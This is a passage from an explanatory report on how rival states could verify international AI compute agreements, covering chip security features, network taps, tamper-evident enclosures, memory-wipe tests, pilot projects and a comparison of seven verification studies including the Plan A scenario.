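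A company and its national regulator can usually buy equipment from a supplier they both trust. Rival states may have no such supplier, since Beijing has little reason to rely on a security feature from Nvidia, or Washington on one from Huawei. Baker and colleagues describe two options, which are to build the checks into the AI chip or to monitor the chip with separate devices. Checks inside the chip could eventually have the smallest margins of error, because they read the code and data directly instead of inferring them from power or traffic. But they are harder to secure, because the prover owns the chip doing the checking.

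### Secure boot and signed reports

Secure boot is meant to make a chip start only with approved system software, the low-level programs that control everything else it does. A small program fixed in the chip checks the digital signature on the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after. The chip's vendor normally decides which software to approve. Under a treaty, the parties could give that power to the verifier, who would approve only software that records the chip's work.

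If the chip also holds a secret key that its owner can't read or replace, the software can sign those records. For example, it could sign a record that a particular program, run on particular data, produced a particular set of weights. Such a record would support precise claims about a model's training that no power meter can. A limited version of this already exists as open-source software.

However, a genuine report does not show that the chip did nothing else. A developer could run a forbidden job and delete the report, or switch secure boot off temporarily. Baker and colleagues therefore want secure boot to stay on permanently, with software that signs a record of every job and random inspections to look for tampering. The software also has to identify the data it records. Weights and training data are both stored as numbers in memory, and a prover could disguise forbidden data as something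 else.

### Confidential Computing

The enclave in the British trial with Anthropic used Confidential Computing, which builds on secure boot and adds a signature to show that the result came from the agreed program. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced versions.

When the prover and verifier are rivals, both rely on the same hardware to protect their secrets. A prover that can break into the enclave can read the secret test questions and forge the score, while a verifier that can break in can take the weights. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

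Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips would withstand an attack by a state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security features. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. When the RAND study came out, Nvidia did not pay outsiders for finding flaws. Companies that did rarely offered more than $100,000, which is small compared with what a hidden training run could be worth to a government.

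Hackers regularly bypassed secure boot on iPhones in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. RAND acknowledges that existing AI chips may be secure enough despite the problems described above. But unlike an independent hacker, a state can keep a chip in its own laboratory for months and may control the company that designed or manufactured it.

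### Why installed chips set the pace

A vendor can fix some flaws with a software update, but flaws in the circuits or in read-only memory require replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia had sold more than 4 million chips by October 2025.

Waiting for owners to upgrade is cheaper but slow. Suppose there are 10 million AI chips in the world, and manufacturers deliver 5 million a year. Even if every chip delivered from tomorrow had a perfect security design, half of all chips would still lack it after two years. The old ones would be slower, but they could still train models, so the parties would have to switch them off or watch them in some other way. Manufacturers would also need years to design the new chip before they could start delivering it.

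This is the main argument for external devices. The working draft on low-trust verification calls for equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. For those 4 million H100s, 1 per cent would be $1.2 billion. Engineers can retrofit power sensors, seals, cameras and taps on a building's outer cables, but secure boot of the required quality needs new chips, as does a proposal that Cankaya and colleagues mention for monitoring circuits inside the chip's memory.

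Taps on the links inside a cluster are harder to classify. The parts that carry data between neighbouring chips are often proprietary, and manufacturers may package them together with the chip. Manufacturers would have to redesign those parts to let a tap read all of this traffic. A tap placed further from the chips is easier to install but captures less of the traffic.

### Seals, locked boxes and licences

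A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector who examines it see that someone has opened it, provided the intruder couldn't repair or copy the seal, but it doesn't keep anyone out. A tamper-proof enclosure would have to defeat the intrusion, for example by erasing a key when someone opens the box. Tiny manufacturing variations also give some chips a kind of fingerprint, which makes them hard to swap for a copy.

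The working draft uses all of these as extra protection but relies on none alone. A verifier can't know every technique a rival has for opening a box, and according to the draft, full assurance against a highly capable state may never be possible. It therefore proposes that cameras, sensors or guards from diverse backgrounds watch the equipment for as long as it is in use. A seal then only has to resist tampering for the minutes when surveillance lapses, which is much easier than resisting it for months in a hostile laboratory.

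Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, combine a secure enclosure with a small processor that checks the data going to and from the AI chip. In some designs the processor can also block the data. Because the processor is separate from the AI chip, its designers can keep it simple and prioritize security over speed. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for research on the idea, according to Baker and colleagues.

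In the more ambitious versions, the enclosure would refuse to run work that breaks the rules, or would slow the chip down unless it regularly received a new licence. This would help with hidden clusters, because the check would travel with the chip. How much it would help depends on the licence period. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s with 30 days left on its licences could still perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is well under a limit of 10^26 but twenty times MIRI's proposed ceiling. Chips sold without the enclosure would not need a licence.

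Licences also give someone the power to switch off a rival's data centres. RAND suggests requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, a few of the prover's own chips could issue the licences while the verifier monitors every message to and from them. The verifier would then learn how many chips were in use but could not turn them off.

### Taps and sensors both sides can accept

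Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* calls a tap a critical point of failure for both the verifier and the prover. The verifier needs to know that the prover has not altered the fingerprints the tap sends out, and the prover needs to know that the tap sends nothing else.

Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree on one simple, public design, perhaps developed jointly. The prover could watch the devices being made, scan them and take a random sample apart. Suppose the verifier delivers 1,000 taps and the prover dismantles 50. If 50 of the 1,000 contain a hidden transmitter, the prover has a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one tap contains a transmitter, the chance of finding it is 5 per cent, even though a single transmitter in the right place might be enough to steal a model.

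The prover therefore also needs its own copy of everything the tap sends, as the working draft proposes. The verifier is in a better position when inspecting for sabotage, because a prover that disables one tap in 1,000 usually hides only a small part of its work.

RAND treats chip inspection as a research problem that might be solved by scanning a chip's layout and comparing it with the published design. The working draft assumes that this problem won't be solved in time. Under its rules, neither side trusts a chip it did not make, even after inspecting it. Instead, each side makes its own processors, and the two sides' processors calculate the same fingerprints independently. To cheat, a side would have to make its rival's processor produce false results that still matched later checks, because shutting the processor down would not be enough. This would be difficult, although a state could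 rehearse the attack in secret on a replica.

Electrical sensors are easier to agree on. The coil in Kimpson's experiment contains no software, and both sides can test such a coil with a known current. The electronics that record its signal still need protection, but they are much simpler than an AI chip.

As with power sensors, fitting a tap to every AI chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* also raises unresolved engineering questions. Splitting the light in an optical fibre weakens the signal, and it is unclear whether the fast links inside a cluster would then need amplifiers. One stream of data may also be spread over several fibres. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the prover must share the key for a tap to be useful.

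### Rooms with two sets of guards

The records from taps and sensors have to be analyzed somewhere. Securing one room of computers is easier than securing every chip in a country, so several proposals concentrate the sensitive work in a small, jointly protected site.

In the RAND version, the verifier supplies, guards and runs the computers, while the prover controls the space around them. The prover decides which cables leave the room, surrounds it with metal to block radio signals, supervises the operators and searches them on the way out. The verifier can believe the result because it owns the machines, and the prover can accept the arrangement because only a few agreed bits of information leave the room. Bribed staff could still defeat these protections, but the prover already accepts that risk in its own data centres.

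The verifier's machines may need to rerun code written for the prover's chips. Imitating one AI chip on different hardware can take around 10,000 times as much computation, according to one of RAND's interviewees. The verifier might therefore have to use the same type of chip as the prover, which could contain hidden functions. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips' results with those of other hardware, and using trusted parts for everything around the chips.

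The main scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, combines narrow-purpose devices in ordinary data centres with one "mutually verified data center", possibly on neutral ground, for private calculations. Assuming that a treaty may have to cover even military and intelligence uses of AI, they rate rules about data-centre computation as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. *Plan A*, as described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, would go much further and send all new and existing chips to data centres that both countries can audit.

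### The research still missing

Baker and colleagues list fourteen research and infrastructure priorities. Three of them (funding, pilot projects and attempts by skilled attackers to break the results) apply to every technical method. The table sorts the other eleven by the kind of work they need and gives, for each, a claim that depends on it.

| Kind of work | Unsolved problem | Claim that depends on it |
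|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip security features that outside experts have examined thoroughly | This chip reported every job it ran |
| Hardware | Taps that can cope with a cluster's traffic | The chips exchanged only the declared data |
| Hardware | Suitable power and other sensors | The declared jobs used all the available compute |
| Hardware | Tamper-proof server enclosures | Nobody has altered this server since the inspection |
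| Software analysis | Comparing a scanned chip with its published design | This chip has no hidden functions |
| Software analysis | Finding the real code, weights and data in memory, despite disguises | This model saw only this data |
| Software analysis | Working out from internal traffic what a cluster did | This cluster ran only the declared job |
| Software analysis | Detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun | The declared training produced this model |
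| Software analysis | Predicting how fast a job could run and how much power it should draw | No large job is hidden behind a slow declared one |
| Organisation | Persuading leading chip designers to adopt secure designs | Any claim based on reports from the chips themselves |
| Organisation | Building small clusters that both sides can secure | The model passed a private test |

The software problems are easy to underestimate. Even with an exact copy of a cluster's traffic from a perfect network tap, the verifier would need a way to show that the traffic came only from the declared job. A perfect power meter also does not help much if nobody can predict how much power the job should have drawn.

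RAND found plausible ways to address every obstacle it identified, but it expects that a determined state could get round the technical methods until research on those obstacles makes substantial progress. In early 2025, most of the listed problems were receiving little or no work. Ordinary computer security rarely needs to solve them, because a customer who distrusts the cloud provider can usually trust the chip manufacturer. But in a treaty between rivals, the manufacturer, the provider and the customer may all be working for the same government.

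Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need much less research. According to Baker and colleagues, tracking chips from the factory is also technically easier than the other external checks. Data centres already have security cameras, though a treaty would need tamper-evident ones. RAND's list omits problems with the personnel methods partly because the study was unclassified, so the omission is not evidence that those methods would work against a hostile state.

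### What engineers have built

In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton estimated in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worldwide worked full time on AI verification, and that total spending on technical research for international verification had been less than £15 million. Milton runs Amodo and was asking the British government to invest, so he stood to benefit if the field looked neglected. More researchers are interested in the field than work on it full time; according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), over 100 attended a meeting in May on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

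Besides its pilot in Sheffield, which reruns samples of inference on a single rack, Amodo has tested a way to prove that a server has erased its memory. If a cluster starts empty and every cable has a tap, any model found on it later must have arrived over a tapped cable or been produced on the cluster since.

Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to check that a server's memory has been wiped. The verifier sends a short key, from which the server calculates a very long series of numbers and writes them over everything in its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. The server's main processor can do about 41,000 steps of the calculation in that time, but recalculating a missing number would take at least 65,536. A correct answer within the time limit therefore means that the number was stored at that location and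 nothing else was.

From tests on its own hardware, Amodo estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks and more than 24 hours with them, because a tray can have 15 terabytes of disk space and the test disk averaged only about 160 megabytes per second. Amodo expects to reduce the data it can't wipe, such as essential drivers, to less than one gigabyte. A gigabyte is far too small to hold a frontier model, but if each tray kept that much and a cheat could use all of it, about 800 trays could together hide the 810 gigabytes of a 405-billion-parameter model. The trays also have to be wiped at the same time, or the prover could move data from one to another. Nobody has yet dealt with the memory in network switches.

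A limit on connection speed is simpler than a tap, because the device counts data without reading it. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested such a limit on two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Generating images, the most demanding inference they tested, peaked at about 0.7 megabytes per second, so a limit of 1 megabyte per second separated training from inference. Loading a model also exceeded the limit, so a real rule would have to allow for that.

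The experiment also tested a training method that cut communication traffic about a hundredfold, and the limit reportedly still held. At 1 megabyte per second, one uncompressed exchange of the 8-billion-parameter model's 16 gigabytes of weights would take almost four and a half hours. However, the monitor was a program on the servers, and a real prover could have falsified its readings, so the experiment supports the choice of limit but doesn't show that the meter can be trusted. Amodo has built a prototype that enforces such a limit with separate network processors, and both Amodo and another group, Ulyssean, have built physical taps.

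Lucid Computing's test site is the most direct attempt to find out whether such equipment survives an attack. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute. The project aims to test claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded. A replacement control card starts before the rest of the server, checks the server's low-level software and signs its power readings. The processors' Confidential Computing features identify the model, and a special network card restricts traffic. Another machine compares this evidence with the declared jobs.

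Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute plans the attacks without showing Lucid the plan. The attacks include forged reports from the chips, false power readings, hidden network channels and physical tampering. The project is to last 18 months.

One target is to estimate compute from power with an error of at most 10 per cent, which would be useful for simple claims. But at a site with 100,000 H100s, that error could hide 10,000 of them, enough to perform 10^24 operations in a day and a half. Lucid says that the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it can't detect chips outside the monitored site.

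Amodo's own progress review, as Lucid summarises it, finds that the algorithms are much further along than the work of building them into a secure installation. It rates the security of the rerunning machines, the reporting of results, tap installation, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Attempts to defeat the rerunning system had not started.

Milton proposes that Britain's AI Security Institute begin by reviewing pilots such as the one in Sheffield. More ambitiously, the institute could attack the pilot by trying to disguise what kind of work the chips are doing. Milton also wants international experiments in 2027. Britain has a precedent in the mock weapons inspections it staged at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. A similar exercise at a data centre could test whether the equipment protects the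 prover. Testing whether it protects the verifier would require people with the skills and budget of an intelligence service to try to fool it. RAND recommends that step after the first pilots and before the devices are mass-produced.

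## How the main verification studies compare

Between November 2024 and November 2026, seven studies examined what one government could verify about another's AI development. Their conclusions seem to conflict. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues at Oxford concluded that verifying many agreements "appears possible even without speculative advances in verification technology". In the same month, Baker and colleagues at RAND predicted that chip features and monitoring devices "will likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" in research. A month earlier, the UN brief reported expert estimates ranging from two years to "total impossibility".

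The authors were not all judging the same claim, however, or assuming the same opponent.

| Study | Claim to verify | Access assumed | Opponent assumed | Ready now | Needs development | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms*, MIRI, November 2024 | Chips are where the owner declared them; known chips do no large training run; model tests are authentic | Inspectors inside data centres, sometimes with a look at the code | Well-resourced state | Physical inspections | Most other methods | Years of research; under two years for one add-on device |
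| UN brief, June 2025 | Amount, place and use of compute; training data; safety tests | From audits to built-in hardware checks | From a cooperative company to a rival state | Audits and self-reports | Hardware that resists a state | Hardware checks between states: two years and tens of millions of dollars, or never |
| Harack and colleagues, Oxford, July 2025 | Compliance with five families of agreement | Cooperation from both states, without exposing secrets | Rival state, including its army and spies | Pooling resources; sharing chips or knowledge, within limits | Monitoring devices and a jointly verified data centre | Five years of serious effort |
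| Baker and colleagues, RAND, July 2025 | Large-scale AI work obeys rules on models, data and code | Staff, and devices in data centres | State determined to hide violations | Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence, for some assurance | Chip features, taps and sensors | No date or total in the summary |
| Scher and colleagues, MIRI, November 2025 | No training above a low ceiling | Inspectors at every declared site | State that may run a secret project | Counting, gathering and switching off chips | Ways to check chips that keep running | 120 days to gather the chips, or two years in the slower schedule |
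| AI Futures Project, Plan A, July 2026 | No secret project can keep up with the open ones | Mutual inspection and published research | Rival state cheating as hard as it can | Declarations and chip records | Monitoring devices | One to two years; billions of dollars |
| Shih and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026 | Shared US-China safety commitments, restated as concrete claims | Whatever both governments accept | China and the US, each checking the other | Varies by method | Research, testing and talks with officials and industry | No date or cost in the abstract |

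The seven studies share contributors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Aaron Scher co-wrote both MIRI studies, contributed to the Oxford one and joined the expert discussion behind the UN brief. Miles Brundage worked on the Oxford and RAND studies and joined the same discussion, as did Baker and Harack. These contributors had probably heard each other's arguments, so their remaining disagreements are more informative than their agreements.

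### Same words, different claims

The Oxford study reaches an optimistic conclusion partly because it covers agreements that require little checking of computations. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources, as European states once did with coal and steel, as verifiable today. They give the same rating to agreements to share chips or knowledge of AI risks, provided the sender can tolerate some risk of misuse. They rate rules about what data centres compute, which include every limit on training, as "No" today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. Even after five years, they expect only a "Maybe" for detecting and responding to computing emergencies, and limited success with AI-enabled weapons.

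Baker and colleagues studied only rules on models, data and code. On those rules they agree with the Oxford team that a determined state could get round today's technical checks and that research could change this.

The two groups also judge technology by different standards. Harack and colleagues call a method non-speculative if it needs no scientific breakthrough, even if someone still has to design the devices and install them in thousands of buildings. Baker and colleagues ask whether a state could defeat the equipment. Both assessments can be true, because a method that needs no new science may still be unusable today.

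The UN brief's range, from two years to impossible, applies only to hardware-enabled checks between states. Elsewhere, the brief lists several things that people can verify "today or in the near future", including where a model's training data came from. This is compatible with RAND's doubts about verifying all of a model's data if the list assumes a cooperative company. The list does not specify whom the checks must work against, and according to the brief, audits would require "some access and trust".

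### Two claims under every study

This section compares the studies on the same two claims, "this site is shut" and "no banned training took place anywhere". None of the studies rates these exact claims, so the scores are inferences from their conclusions.

| Study | "This site is shut" | "No banned training took place anywhere" |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms* | Yes, once inspectors get in | No; difficult even at known sites |
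| UN brief | Yes, now or soon | Experts disagree about whether rival states could ever verify it |
| Harack and colleagues | Probably | No today; yes for data centres after five years |
| Baker and colleagues | Probably, for a large site | Not robustly, and only for large-scale training |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | No, but inspectors could limit how many chips are missing |
| AI Futures Project | Yes | No; Plan A tolerates a small hidden share |
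| Shih and colleagues | Depends on the access both sides accept | Open |

No study supports a "yes" today for the claim about training, and the first six support at least a "probably" for the claim about the shut site. The study by Shih and colleagues is harder to score because it describes methods that "vary in maturity" and leaves practical arrangements to further research and talks. It sorts the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust.

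The Oxford team's "Yes" after five years is the most optimistic entry in the last column, and it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train one model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better methods will quickly reduce the compute needed, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions. However, the scheme monitors only data centres that the verifier knows about, so verification "anywhere" would still depend on finding the others.

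### How long it would take

Forecasts of when the technology will be ready differ even for the same claim and the same opponent. Harack and colleagues allow five years. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of Plan A, puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away. In 2024, *Mechanisms* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of a secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

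Those two years have now passed, and the field has only small pilots. This doesn't refute the estimate, because so few engineers work on verification full time, but it suggests that most of Oxford's five years still lie ahead. One to two years looks optimistic for a complete system, since Lucid's two-server test alone will take 18 months.

The cost estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred. The optimists in the UN brief speak of "tens of millions of dollars", while Plan A puts the cost of the first verification hardware in the single-digit billions. These figures probably cover different things. The world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, going by the smuggling estimates discussed earlier, so $50 million would be little more than $2 per H100-equivalent. That total might pay for designing a device but not for making and installing it everywhere.

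### Plan A and the missing one per cent

Plan A is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explains its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

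- The parties forbid very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research.
- Companies publish what happens in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders.
- If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since it began.

The case for verification rests on three figures that are easy to confuse. According to Kokotajlo, about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies, not in laptops or small firms' servers. This figure applies when nobody is hiding chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The third figure is for deliberate cheating. A supplement to Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could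 divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The supplement is quoted in a discussion under the post *additional research for plan a*.

The estimate is a share of the world's compute, not of China's. The smuggling estimates imply that China had about 9 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If China had the same share when the deal began, 1.4 per cent of the world's compute would be about 16 per cent of China's, and 0.1 per cent would be about 1 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's summary, that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips would be at sites the Americans could audit, is therefore much stronger than the estimate supports.

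The estimate also assumes that the US government carries out the plan's policies competently. Smugglers had already brought about 3 per cent of the world's compute into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the 1.4 per cent at the top of Plan A's range. Not all of those chips would be available for a secret project, and Beijing might declare many of them. Even so, the 1.4 per cent is a forecast of what better controls would achieve rather than an observed limit.

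The same discussion gives the median amount of diverted compute as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project. This is more than today's largest known site has. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that much compute would perform 10^26 operations in less than a day and 10^24 in 14 minutes. A verifier who has accounted for 99 per cent of the world's compute therefore still can't say that nobody exceeded a ceiling on operations.

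Plan A doesn't depend on that claim. It argues that a secret project with so little compute could not overtake the open ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This claim is much easier to support with a rough count of chips, but it is partly a prediction about how AI develops. That prediction could be wrong even if a perfect inspection confirmed how many chips are missing.

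### Could a small project win?

Kokotajlo argues that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the far larger open projects could do it within a few months, so the race without a deal must be even more dangerous. In the simplest model, where speed is proportional to compute, work that takes two years on 1 per cent of the compute would take about a week on all of it.

This is a good argument for preferring the deal to the race, but it doesn't show that the deal is safe. The open projects would obey limits while the secret one ignored them. If two years were enough, a deal meant to last more than a decade would fail, though the race might have failed sooner.

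Better methods could also reduce the amount of compute that matters. A critic in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find and publish a learning method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A's rule on publishing research would then help a secret project, which could copy every published advance. Someone replying under *additional research for plan a* agrees that methods spread to secret projects but points out that compute doesn't. The scenario therefore lets compute grow but tightly limits new methods.

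That choice leaves companies with extra compute, which Tom Davidson, another critic the post cites, calls "dry tinder" because they could quickly turn it to forbidden research if the deal collapsed. Limiting the number of chips instead would avoid this, and the post's author thinks it would also be easier to enforce. The author says team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

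These disputes explain why the studies set such different minimum sizes. RAND looks at thousands of chips running for months, the Oxford study aims to cover small data centres too, and MIRI's draft starts at 16 H100s. The studies largely agree about how hard a small cluster is to find, but disagree about how much harm it could do.

### What Plan A would cost and how long it would last

Plan A estimates that, after an initial outlay of billions of dollars, verification would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion one. That percentage is reasonably consistent with the initial outlay. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, replacing the stock at the end of 2025 would cost about $660 billion, and 0.1 to 1 per cent of that is $0.7 billion to $6.6 billion. A deal in 2029 would have to cover many more chips.

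Plan A would add to the expense of the devices by moving existing chips to licensed sites and making the new data centres deliberately easy to destroy. One way to do the latter is to give each chip a licence that only the rival can renew. The other is to put the buildings within the rival's reach, such as new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats these countries merely as convenient locations. He also fears that such valuable, exposed sites would tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm. Kokotajlo replies to the first objection that the parties could pick any country that wanted the data centres, and that several probably would.

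Verification also has to lead to a decision. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make compute visible but has no procedures for deciding what to do next. This matters because the plan's estimate of hidden compute covers only cheating that leaves no unambiguous evidence. The US might have ambiguous evidence, such as an odd power reading and a nervous informant, and someone would have to decide whether that justified destroying data centres.

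The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. According to Friedman, they also estimate a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years, equivalent to a risk of about 6 per cent a year. Together, these estimates imply a 3 to 10 per cent chance that the deal happens and gets through its first decade without collapse or serious damage.

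Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He suggests requiring the companies to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and at most 20 per cent for research and training, which perhaps take up half today. He guesses, without having worked it out in detail, that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. Even an audit with an error of six percentage points could easily distinguish 20 per cent from half. Verifying China's compliance would be harder, but would come later.

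### The test ban of 1963

According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, whether negotiators consider a rule will depend largely on whether the parties can verify it. The best-known precedent is the nuclear test ban of August 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain wanted to ban all tests, but the treaty they signed covered only the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. Explosions there spread radioactive debris that other countries could detect from far away. An underground test mostly produced a tremor, which could resemble an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites.

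By early 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year and the Soviets had offered up to three, so the two sides were closer than this suggests. Better seismometers might have closed the gap, but so might a compromise on the number of inspections. The difficulty of checking was a real obstacle, but it also suited both governments because they wanted to keep testing, which they did underground for almost three more decades.

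The claim that a site is shut resembles the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, because outsiders can detect the large effects of a breach. The claim that no banned training took place anywhere resembles a ban on underground tests, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty left out. The comparison also suggests that a treaty limiting only large training runs would encourage developers to do more with inference and small experiments, which are harder to check.

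The partial test ban was still worth having, because radioactive fallout was one of the main harms people wanted to stop. A partial AI agreement might be less useful. If the danger comes mainly from better methods, a treaty that leaves out research because nobody can check it may not address most of that danger.

Governments can still agree to rules they cannot verify, if they are willing to risk being deceived. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without any system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large biological weapons programme.

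When a rule is too precise to check, its drafters can also make it broader. MIRI's draft would require owners to switch off every chip whose use nobody can verify, even if its work is harmless, whereas negotiators in 1963 left the tests they could not monitor out of the ban.

### Buying access instead of technology

*Mechanisms* makes the strongest case against the idea that agreements must wait for better devices. It concludes that verifying many agreements is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", given enough political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries. It acknowledges that most of its methods need years of research, but argues that access can often replace technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre don't need chips that report their own location.

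*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those that need little or no access, those that need the suspected country's permission, and those that depend on rules about hardware. With enough permission, inspectors can read code as well as count chips. According to *Mechanisms*, even temporary access to code could give a verifier correctly labelled examples of a site's work, which would make later work easier to classify from power readings.

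Plan A takes this further than any other study. If everyone can read the logs from research data centres as the work happens, verifiers need much less technology for keeping secrets. Kokotajlo prefers public logs to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could misbehave between visits or pass off dangerous training as safety research. Rival companies reading the logs would have the expertise and the motive to notice.

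But neither permission nor published logs can reveal an undeclared cluster. Harack and colleagues add a political limit, which they call the transparency-security tradeoff. Proof of compliance can also reveal what a state wants to protect, especially if its army uses the same chips. A government might willingly open a commercial data centre but refuse to open a military one under any terms.

Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick cooperation. The test ban came less than ten months after the Cuban crisis, but the fear of nuclear war was not enough for the two sides to close the gap between three inspections and seven. In 1987 they accepted years of inspections at missile factories. Political will can lead states to grant a great deal of access, but negotiators can't count on having it in time.

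US-China talks on AI are at a much earlier stage. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start them at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that concerns about access and verification will make the talks fragile.

Relying on access alone is also expensive if it means shutting down whatever inspectors can't check. If the parties switched off 4 million H100s that cost $120 billion and would have lasted five years, each idle year would waste $24 billion worth of chips. Monitoring devices at 1 per cent of the hardware's price would cost $1.2 billion, a twentieth of that amount. This leaves out the value of the lost services, so it understates the case for developing the devices early.

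Governments can give inspectors access within weeks of a political decision, but verification devices take years to develop. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* therefore recommends preparing in two ways. Engineers would develop secure, affordable methods of checking hardware that protect secrets, and governments would set up an initial system with known gaps. This system would establish the legal authority for inspections and the habit of carrying them out, so that governments could close the gaps quickly once they wanted to. They could start with a few routine visits to declared data centres in each country, using equipment inspectors already have.
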